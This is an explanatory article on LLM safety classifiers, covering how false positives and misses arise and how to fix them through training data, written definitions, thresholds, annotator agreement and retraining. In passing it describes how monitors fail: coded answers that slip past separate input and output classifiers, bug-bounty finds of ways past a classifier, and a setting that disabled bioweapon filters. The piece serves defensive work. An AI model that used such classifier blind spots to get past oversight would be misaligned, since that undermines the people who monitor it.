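# Changing what a language model's safety classifier flags: training data or written definition

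## What is a safety classifier, and what decides what it flags?

A safety classifier, or guardrail model, is a model that scores whether a language model's input or output belongs to an unwanted category, such as threats of violence or help with making a chemical weapon. It is usually much smaller than the language model it guards, and it is one of several protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists classifiers alongside refusals trained into the language model and offline detection after the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar mix.

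A classifier can wrongly flag a permitted item (a false positive) or let an unwanted one through (a false negative, or miss). Developers who find too many errors of either kind can change the examples the classifier learned from, or rewrite the definition, the written statement of what the unwanted category includes and excludes. How much either change can achieve depends on how the system is built.

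### One request through a guarded model

Suppose a student asks a chatbot why bleach and ammonia are dangerous together. Before the chatbot writes anything, an input classifier scores the request. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a flag even if the student's question would not.

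If the request passes, the model starts to answer and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic whose output classifier estimates, at every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set value. Checking input and output separately leaves a gap, because an answer in coded language can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap with a classifier that scores the answer together with the preceding conversation.

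Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so developers often put a lighter one in front. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. The probe can tolerate more false alarms because flagging an exchange only triggers the second check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar system, in which small, fast classifiers pick out content about biology or self-harm and a slower reasoning model reviews it, in some cases asynchronously so that the user does not have to wait.

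The system then compares the final score with the threshold, the score above which it flags an item, and a flag triggers an action. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a manual for software developers, explains that developers receive an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it. The refusal can arrive before any output or in the middle of an answer. Developers can also arrange a fallback, which sends the same request to another, typically less capable model. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and for those the refusal stands. Flags can also serve as records. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post for general readers, raises the possibility of monitoring for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigating them.

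### The chain behind a verdict

The score and the threshold are the last steps in a longer process. Developers first decide what they want, such as blocking help with chemical weapons while allowing help with chemistry homework, and write this down as a definition. People or machines then use the definition to label examples as unwanted or permitted, and these labelled examples form the training set. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers inside the model, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The weights then produce a score for each new item, and the threshold determines whether that score is high enough to flag it.

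Errors can enter at every step from the definition to the trained classifier. The definition may omit a case that its writers would have settled easily had they thought of it. Labels may also depart from the definition. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that imprecise instructions at OpenAI made annotators rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels interfered with the model's learning. A training set also contains only a sample of what people will ask, and the classifier scores other requests by their resemblance to that sample. If nearly every training example that mentioned bleach and ammonia were unwanted, the student's question could score high even though the definition plainly permits it.

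The student gets the same refusal whichever link failed, so from a complaint alone, the developers can learn very little about what to repair to fix a false positive.

### Where the definition sits

The oldest of the three common designs is a classifier trained on human labels. Markov and colleagues started with five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided several into subcategories, including some for permitted content. Quoting someone's hateful remark to comment on it, for example, does not count as unwanted. Annotators labelled text by written instructions, auditors checked samples of their work, and regular meetings about disputed cases led to clearer instructions. The classifier learns the definition only through the annotators' labels; in OpenAI's words, such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". Editing the policy therefore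 doesn't change what the classifier flags until someone relabels the affected examples and retrains it.

In Sharma and colleagues' design, a language model does most of the labelling work that annotators would otherwise do by hand. The developers write a definition, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists restricted and permitted content, and the language model generates training examples from it. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. What the classifier learns from these examples is stored in its weights, so a rewritten constitution takes effect only after new examples are generated and the classifier is trained again.

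A policy-adaptive classifier receives the definition along with each item it judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, work this way. If the definition is reworded, the new wording applies from the next item onwards, without any change to the model's weights. The weights still determine how the model interprets the definition and how well it applies it.

### Counting the errors

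Testers count four kinds of classifier result: unwanted items flagged (true positives, TP), unwanted items missed (false negatives, FN), permitted items flagged (false positives, FP) and permitted items passed (true negatives, TN). They use these counts to calculate three ratios.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unwanted items that the classifier flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted items that it flags.
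- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are unwanted.

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one class only. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on how common unwanted content is. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are unwanted, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05% will correctly flag 90 exchanges and wrongly flag about 500, so its precision will be about 15%.

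| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 unwanted exchanges and flags about 500 harmless ones beside them. Precision is 90 / 590, or about 15%. Roughly five out of six flags are wrong, although the classifier passes 99.95% of harmless traffic. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and a share p of unwanted content in the traffic:

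precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision to only about 17%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 26%.

The 0.01% rate of unwanted content assumed in the example is realistic, at least for some categories. Among user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At a rate of 0.04%, the same classifier would have a precision of about 42%. Test sets usually contain similar numbers of unwanted and permitted items, so precision measured on them doesn't reflect how rare unwanted content is in real use. In a study that a software company commissioned, Tuzhykov (2026, in *SITO*) tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages. Precision was 95.7% on English social-engineering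 messages, about half of which were harmful. For traffic with 1% harmful messages, he calculates a deliberately cautious lower bound on precision of 8.3%.

Companies often publish another number, the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. It is (TP + FP) divided by all traffic, or 0.059% in the example. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their production system over a month of live traffic. A flag rate is not a false positive rate, although the two are close when unwanted content is very rare. Readers can't tell from a flag rate how many of the flags were justified or how much unwanted content the classifier missed.

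### The threshold

What a classifier flags also depends on its threshold, which is much easier to change than the examples or the definition. A language model used as a classifier can produce a graded score. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the first token of the model's reply is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" can be compared with a threshold set anywhere between 0 and 1. Changing the threshold requires no new labels or training. Lowering it catches more unwanted items but also flags more harmless ones.

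Changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. For example, a classifier might give two unwanted items scores of 0.95 and 0.60, and two permitted items scores of 0.80 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.9 misses the unwanted item at 0.60, while a threshold of 0.5 catches it but also flags the permitted item at 0.80. No threshold gets all four right, because a permitted item scores higher than an unwanted one. To fix that, the developers have to change the weights or, in a policy-adaptive classifier, possibly the definition.

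Tuzhykov's results show the opposite fault, in which the scores are good but the rule that turns them into actions is too lenient. For messages about gambling harm, the ROC-AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one) was 1.000, so the scores separated the two classes perfectly. Yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. A better cut-off would have removed every error on those 236 English test cases without retraining, though it might not do so on real messages.

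Developers usually decide how many false positives they will tolerate, then choose the threshold that catches the most harmful content within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers, and kept the one that blocked the most attacks while staying within set limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. An earlier prototype, whose design and thresholds put robustness first, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

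Such a limit holds only for the traffic on which the developers measured it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each of several monitors to flag 1% of a pool of 10,000 benign WildChat messages. The same monitors, at the same thresholds, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool, drawn from another public chat collection and passed through the same filters. A developer whose users move from casual chat to laboratory work might see a similar increase in false positives.

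Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard that reasons in text before it answers, and finds that 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one. When its false positive rate was held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Many commercial services return no score at all, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes of Microsoft's and Amazon's, so an outside tester has only the verdicts to work from.

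### Flagging harmless content on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. Developers who worry more about missing harmful content than about complaints may add a safety margin, where the classifier also blocks content that is probably harmless so that less harmful content gets through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this practice for Claude Fable 5, a model that is strong at finding software flaws. The company deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The margin also protects against some attacks, because a user who finds a narrow way around the classifier may reach only harmless content that the margin had blocked.

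A follow-up post by Anthropic gives a written definition that sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign uses. Dual use means that the same task serves both attackers and defenders. The classifiers should block the prohibited and high-risk requests. Most of the margin lies in the low-risk tier, where the company expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction. The classifiers also catch some benign work, such as debugging.

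Developers can make a classifier block a margin of benign content around the harmful content in two ways. Lowering the threshold adds whatever the classifier scores just under the old one, which may include content that no human would call borderline. Widening the definition, and labelling the neighbouring content as unwanted, adds the content that the developers chose. The choice can also change the reported false positive rate. Anthropic counts blocked benign requests as false positives, even where it meant to block them. A developer who wrote the margin into the definition and tested against that definition could count the same blocks as correct, and would report a lower false positive rate even though the classifier refused just as many requests.

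## How can you tell whether the definition or the training data is at fault?

To find out why a classifier flagged the student's question about bleach and ammonia, the developers need two more judgments of the question, one that applies the written definition literally and one that reflects what they want. If both permit the question, the classifier has departed from a sound definition, and the fix is probably in the training data. If the definition forbids the question but the developers would allow it, a classifier that followed the definition more closely would still flag it.

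### Judging each error twice

Developers begin with a sample of the classifier's false positives and misses. At least two experts, who can't see the classifier's score or verdict, independently label each item from the text of the definition and note the clause they relied on. They have to apply the text even where they think it is foolish, because filling a gap with common sense would hide the gap. The people responsible for the policy then decide whether each item should have been flagged. The experts label first because people who already know what the developers want tend to read it into the wording.

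For a false positive, the two rounds point to one of four causes.

| By the definition alone | What the developers want | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Permitted | The classifier departs from a clear definition | Correct or add training examples and retrain |
| Unwanted | Permitted | The definition is wrong | Rewrite it, then relabel and retrain if the classifier learned it from examples |
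| Experts disagree | Permitted or undecided | The definition is unclear | Decide the disputed cases and write the decisions down |
| Either | Blocked on purpose | Intended safety margin | Keep the margin, or decide to narrow it |

The same sorting works for misses with the labels reversed, except that a safety margin never explains a miss.

When the classifier's decision on an item contradicts a clear definition, the developers can check the training examples most similar to that item. Annotators may have labelled those examples against the definition, or the training set may contain hardly any similar examples. If there are plenty and they are labelled correctly, the threshold or the model itself is more likely to be at fault.

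A definition can be wrong because its writers considered only one kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) treats some innocently meant requests as risky, such as asking for the appropriate dose of a drug. A definition that covers only malicious requests would miss a dangerous answer about doses. Developers could get the behaviour they want by labelling such examples as unsafe even though the definition doesn't cover them, but the error would return as soon as someone used the definition to label new examples.

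Experts also need a record of what the developers block on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, so they may be working as intended when they block a biologist's request. Without such a record, someone could mistake the block for an error, change the training data, and remove protection that the developers wanted.

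A few hundred errors are often enough to decide which remedy to try first. If 80 of 200 randomly sampled errors come from the definition, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 33% to 47%. Complaints aren't a random sample, because some users complain far more readily than others. Developers can avoid this bias by sampling false positives at random from flagged traffic, where they are usually easy to find.

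### How the two kinds of error combine

When an item can only be labeled unwanted or permitted, a wrong label means either that the classifier departed from a correct definition or that it followed a wrong one, but not both. If the definition is wrong about an item and the classifier departs from it, the item gets the label the developers wanted.

Write C for the classifier's verdict, D for the definition's and I for the intended one. Then:

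P(C ≠ I) = P(C ≠ D) + P(D ≠ I) − 2 · P(C ≠ D and D ≠ I)

The first two terms both include the overlap, but the items in it are not errors in the end, so the formula subtracts the overlap twice.

Suppose experts check 1,000 items. The classifier departs from the definition on 50 of them, the definition is wrong on 60, and both happen on 20.

| | Definition is right | Definition is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
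| Classifier follows the definition | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Classifier departs from it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The classifier makes 50 + 60 − 2 × 20 = 70 errors. In 30 of them, it departs from the definition where the definition is correct, and in the other 40, it follows the definition where the definition is wrong.

Suppose the developers retrain the classifier until it follows the definition perfectly. It stops making the 30 errors, still makes the 40, and starts getting the 20 overlapping items wrong. The total number of errors falls only from 70 to 60, even though the classifier no longer departs from the definition on any of the 50 items. It will now refuse some requests it used to allow, and it may let through some harmful requests it used to stop.

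If the developers instead correct the definition without changing the classifier's weights, a classifier that learned from examples still makes 70 errors. All 70 are now departures from the corrected definition, so retraining on it could in principle remove them all.

Developers can't find the 20 overlapping items by sampling only errors, because the classifier currently gets those items right. Before retraining, experts should therefore also judge a random sample of items the classifier handled correctly.

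The formula no longer holds if there are three possible outcomes, such as answering, refusing and sending the request to a fallback. For example, the developers might want an answer, while the definition calls for refusal and the classifier chooses the fallback. The definition is then wrong and the classifier has misapplied it, but the two errors don't cancel out as they would if the only outcomes were answering and refusing.

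### Measuring whether experts agree

The arithmetic depends on the definition determining a single label for each item. Developers check this by comparing the labels that different experts assigned using only the definition.

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two experts agree, but even two people labelling at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

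κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each expert uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts label 100 items as follows.

| | Expert B: unwanted | Expert B: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: unwanted | 20 | 5 | 25 |
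| Expert A: permitted | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 items, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would choose "unwanted" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of items and "permitted" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the experts had agreed on 2 unwanted and 83 permitted items, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still match on 85% of items, but kappa would be only about 0.13. Developers should therefore compare kappas only between samples with a similar mix of content.

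It helps to calculate kappa for both rounds of judging. If it is low when experts apply the definition but high when the developers state what they want, the developers agree on what they want but haven't written it down clearly. If it is low in both rounds, the developers need to agree on what they want before anyone can improve the wording. A high kappa doesn't prove that the definition is right, or even that the experts read it correctly, because people who trained together can share a misreading.

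### How much disagreement better wording can remove

Experts sometimes disagree for reasons other than the definition. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous wording, and real differences over what counts as harmful. Training the experts and checking their work can reduce mistakes, and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity. Where people's values differ, the developers have to decide how to take those views into account. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values.

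Annotators can't always explain their decisions reliably, so the researchers fitted simple, readable rules to each annotator's past labels. A rule might flag a conversation whenever certain concepts appear together. The researchers tested the method on DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

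Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply, and marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case. Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but the policy itself needs guidance on changing the subject and asking follow-up questions.

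The fitted rules are only approximations. In a test on content about drugs and weapons, they correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels that five language models gave to new items. A reviewer can use them to decide where to look for a cause, but still has to read the disputed items.

In the same test, any two of the five models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples. Developers who use a language model to label their training data could therefore change a large part of it by switching models, even if they kept the same definition. However, the underlying dataset came without detailed guidelines, and a fuller definition might have reduced the conflict.

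Written guidelines seem to reduce disagreement between annotators. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's responses before they had written guidelines and about 3% afterwards. They labelled different items in the two periods and had gained practice by the second, so the guidelines may not account for the whole improvement. Annotators' backgrounds also affected their labels. An annotator with an East Asian background marked as harmful a sentence about a man named Tanaka who was too busy with his job as a ninja, but a North African annotator did not.

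Developers can find many ambiguities by running a small pilot. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tested its guidelines on about 50 samples, then answered questions and revised the text before five people independently labelled each item. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, which the paper treats as evidence that the remaining disagreements didn't come from unclear guidelines. This is weak evidence, because an ambiguous clause is more likely to split people into two groups than five, and five different answers are impossible when there are only two labels.

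*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, offers better evidence because its annotators went back over their disagreements. They initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators read a comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. Developers who rewrote a definition because of the initial figures would have been trying to fix many disagreements that were only annotator errors or compatible answers.

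Some variation in labels may remain however the definition is worded. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists "true" randomness as one of four reasons for conflicting toxicity labels, along with differences between raters, problems in the comments and unclear task descriptions. Developers can estimate the amount of randomness by having an expert relabel some items a few weeks later.

Better-qualified judges may still disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to their different professional frameworks and views of what a good response should do. If the experts advising on a self-harm classifier disagree in this way, the developers will have to choose an approach and write it into the definition.

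Many teams settle conflicting labels by majority vote, which hides the conflict from anyone later tracing an error. Markov and colleagues warn that majority voting can also suppress minority views, particularly in data about marginalised groups. They cite Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), who kept each annotator's labels separate and got results as good as or better than those from merged labels. Storing the individual labels is enough for diagnosis, even if the training set uses the majority label.

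### Finding the misses

Users complain about refusals, but someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it, so developers have to search for harmful requests the classifier missed.

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the traffic that the classifier didn't flag. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* mentions human reviews that audit its automated systems. But this method is very slow when unwanted content is rare. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the classifier missed 10, so an auditor would need to read about 100,000 unflagged exchanges on average to find one miss.

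Auditors can save time by concentrating on items that scored just below the threshold, but they also need to read some low-scoring traffic to find harmful items that the classifier confidently passed. To estimate the total number of misses, they weight each miss by the inverse of the sampling rate. If they read one in 10 of the near-threshold items and one in 10,000 of the rest, a miss from the second group counts as 10,000 misses, so finding one can change the estimate greatly.

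Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past a classifier, produce misses much faster. Participants usually try to obtain content that the organisers have already named as forbidden, so their successes mostly show where the classifier fails to follow its definition, and seldom reveal a harmful topic that the definition's writers forgot. Bounties also don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers, because participants are trying to break the system.

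Developers can also run a slower, stronger classifier over past traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting had disabled blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 contractors. Anthropic had no recorded flags to review, so it ran a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, over the contractors' past messages.

The stronger classifier has to run on traffic that the weaker one passed. The second stage of the system in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* can't be used for this because it receives only exchanges that the first stage has flagged.

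### Anthropic's self-assessment monitoring

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way for Anthropic to look for misses. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether it refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory.

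Business Today reports that the assessment has run since June across a large portion of Claude's traffic and that flagged conversations go for further investigation. The assessment doesn't block anything, but it provides examples for diagnosing the classifiers that do block requests. Zhang and colleagues say that it has helped improve those classifiers.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a language model working from a prompt, flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, and its false positive rate was 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers need the priority scores to decide what to read first.

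The 78% isn't recall, because the comparison leaves out harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Suppose there are 200 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 150 of them, with no false positives. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 150, or 117. It might have flagged none of the other 50, or all of them, so its recall could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%.

The comparison also can't show whether the classifiers use the right definition. If both follow a policy that wrongly permits some harmful request, both will pass it, and this will count as agreement. A conversation that only self-assessment flags may look like a false positive until someone reads it, but Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. To find harmful conversations that both classifiers miss, people still have to read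 a random sample of the traffic that both passed.

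## What happens when you change the training data?

When the training data causes a false positive, such as the flag on the student's question about bleach and ammonia, developers can add examples, correct labels, or give some examples more weight. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. This usually changes the scores of many items besides the ones they meant to fix.

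### One training step

Take a toy classifier that checks a request for three features. It adds 2.0 if the request mentions bleach and ammonia, subtracts 0.6 if it asks whether something is dangerous, and adds 1.5 if it asks how to make a gas. These three numbers are its weights. A standard formula turns their sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The student's question has the first two features, so z is 1.4 and the score is 0.80. The developers label the question as permitted and train on it. The training program measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(s) for an unwanted example and −ln(1 − s) for a permitted one. Here the loss is 1.62, but it would be close to zero if the score were.

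The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Let y be 1 for an unwanted example and 0 for a permitted one, and let xᵢ be 1 if the example has feature i and 0 otherwise. Then:

new wᵢ = wᵢ − η · (s − y) · xᵢ

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If it is 0.5, the two weights that contributed to the student's score each fall by 0.40, and the third stays the same. The scores of other requests that share those features change too.

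| Request | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Why are bleach and ammonia dangerous together? | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| How do I make a gas from bleach and ammonia? | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Is mould on bread dangerous? | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The score of the harmful request in the second row has dropped very little. But if the developers repeated the step on the student's question alone until its score fell to 0.10, the harmful request's score would fall to about 0.85, and with a threshold of 0.9 the classifier would no longer flag it. To prevent this, developers mix new examples with old ones of both classes.

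A language model has billions of weights and learns its own features, which fine-tuning also changes. A training step on one item still moves another item's score to the extent that both scores depend on the same weights.

An output classifier that scores an unfinished answer needs a slightly different loss. Sharma and colleagues give every token the label of the complete answer and add up the cross-entropy losses, so the classifier learns to recognise the harmless-looking opening of a harmful answer. During training, they gradually replace each token's own score with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

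The starting weights also matter. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from a base model, trained only to predict text, than from a version already trained to be helpful and harmless. They suggest that the earlier safety training had trained the model on a different definition of harm. For example, the model might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the classifier's definition covered only chemical weapons.

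### Adding harmless examples in bulk

The simplest response to false positives is to add a lot more harmless examples of every kind. To see what this does, imagine an ideal classifier, whose score for an item is exactly the share of unwanted examples among all training examples like it. The log-odds of its score have two parts:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln(p(x | unwanted) / p(x | permitted)) + ln(N_unwanted / N_permitted)

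The first part compares how often an item like x occurs in each class. The second compares the sizes of the two classes. If the developers double the number of harmless examples but keep the same mix, the first part stays the same and the second falls by ln 2, or about 0.69. This halves the odds for every item, so a score of 0.60 (odds of 1.5 to 1) drops to 0.43 (odds of 0.75 to 1).

The four items from the earlier threshold example would change as follows.

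| Item | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Permitted | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Unwanted | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Permitted | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Including every harmless example twice in the training data doesn't change how the classifier ranks items, so a permitted item that scored above an unwanted one still does. With a threshold of 0.5, the new classifier flags what the old one would have flagged with a threshold of 0.67, so the developers could have raised the threshold instead of retraining. Reweighting the classes has the same effect, because doubling the loss on every harmless example is equivalent to including each one twice.

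Real classifiers aren't ideal, and they will usually learn something from a large batch of new examples about content missing from their earlier training data. But if the new examples resemble the old ones, most of the change is likely to be this uniform shift.

### Adding harmless examples near the boundary

A near-boundary example, such as a harmless question that uses alarming words, closely resembles the opposite class. Adding such examples to the training data changes the classifier's scores for one kind of content but not for most others.

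Markov and colleagues report that their classifier could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful, so an ideal classifier given only the phrase would score it 17/21, or 0.81. Doubling all the harmless examples in the training set would add four more with the phrase and lower the score only to 0.68. Adding 30 harmless examples that contain the phrase would lower it to 0.33 and barely affect the rest of the classifier.

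The phrase also occurs in hateful sentences, and their scores would fall too unless the classifier learned another way to tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. Markov and colleagues therefore wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The classifier then couldn't predict the label from the insult or the word "black" alone.

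They trained a classifier on 69,000 curated synthetic examples and tested it on real traffic. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They also tried adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic to the training data.

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
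|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| With curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| With traffic examples as well | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples improved the detection of hateful content but worsened the detection of graphic violence. Real user requests helped much more in all three categories, probably because they look quite different from public datasets. For example, Markov and colleagues note that the requests were usually much longer.

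Harmless examples can also help a classifier catch more attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained one version of their chemical-weapons classifiers without the synthetic harmless examples, keeping only a fixed pool of benign text. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%. If harmless chemistry questions score high, the threshold has to go up to keep false positives within the set limit, and the classifier misses more attacks.

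Another experiment removed one kind of synthetic example at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless content about other subjects, or harmful content unrelated to chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. A classifier meant only for chemical weapons should pass a plan for a bank robbery and leave it to other protections, but without training examples of harmful content unrelated to chemistry, it can learn to flag harmful content in general.

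*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares training a language model with and without near-boundary examples, in this case harmless examples paired with similar harmful ones. It measures the model's own refusals, not the flags of a separate classifier. On pairs the model hadn't seen, wrongful refusals fell from 33% to 4% with these examples, while refusals of the harmful requests fell from 92% to 88%. That is a very good trade-off for many products, though perhaps not for a weapons classifier. A classifier's developers could catch some of the missed harmful requests by lowering the threshold for flagging.

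Examples near the boundary help only if they are labeled correctly, and they are the hardest to label. Sharma and colleagues found that training their earlier classifiers on attacks generated by a language model improved performance. They left such data out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier.

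Better training examples may not be enough when the subject is difficult. The same chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of the GPQA questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough to apply the distinction.

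Recent classifiers still often flag harmless prompts. *PGuard* (2026) reports results on XSTest and OR-Bench, which test classifiers on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Two existing classifiers, SIREN and NExT-Guard, flagged 22% and 17% of these prompts on average, while the best version of PGuard flagged 6%. On ordinary harmless text traffic, versions of PGuard flagged about 4% to 5% of users' messages.

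### Adding harmful examples the classifier missed

Harmful examples are much harder to collect because they are rare in real traffic. Markov and colleagues addressed this with active learning, which uses the current classifier to help choose what people label next. In each round, the classifier scored about 500,000 items of traffic, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. Some were chosen at random, some for scoring above a threshold, and some for scoring close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

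About 40% of the items that active learning selected belonged to at least one unwanted category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For hateful content with threats, the share was 0.67%, 22 times the 0.03% in the random sample. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random sampling had in every category.

Active learning raises the share of unwanted examples in the training set, but it doesn't cause the uniform shift described above, which comes from choosing examples by their labels. Active learning chooses items before anyone has labelled them, so among items that look alike, the share of unwanted ones stays the same.

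Active learning rarely finds harmful items that the classifier confidently passes, since only the random part of the sample can include them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to look for these items at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The system measures how far each conversation's meaning is from its 10 nearest training examples and keeps the conversations that are unusually far away. When at least 30 of these form a cluster, people decide whether it is a new kind of harm or a new harmless topic.

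Once people have confirmed a gap, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples are about gambling too, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising the topic. The old classifier caught 43% of harmful gambling messages and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. Changing the threshold could not have improved both figures at once, but after retraining the classifier caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%.

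Ming and colleagues tested whether it is efficient to train only on examples the classifier gets wrong. They ran the old classifier eight times on every new example and called an example hard if the classifier made any mistake on it or had an average confidence of 0.8 or less. They then tried different mixtures of hard and easy examples for two threats, gambling and role-play. The old classifier missed many harmful gambling messages, and it flagged most role-play prompts whether or not they were harmful.

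| New examples used | Gambling: recall | Gambling: false positive rate | Role-play: recall | Role-play: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old classifier) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Hard only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
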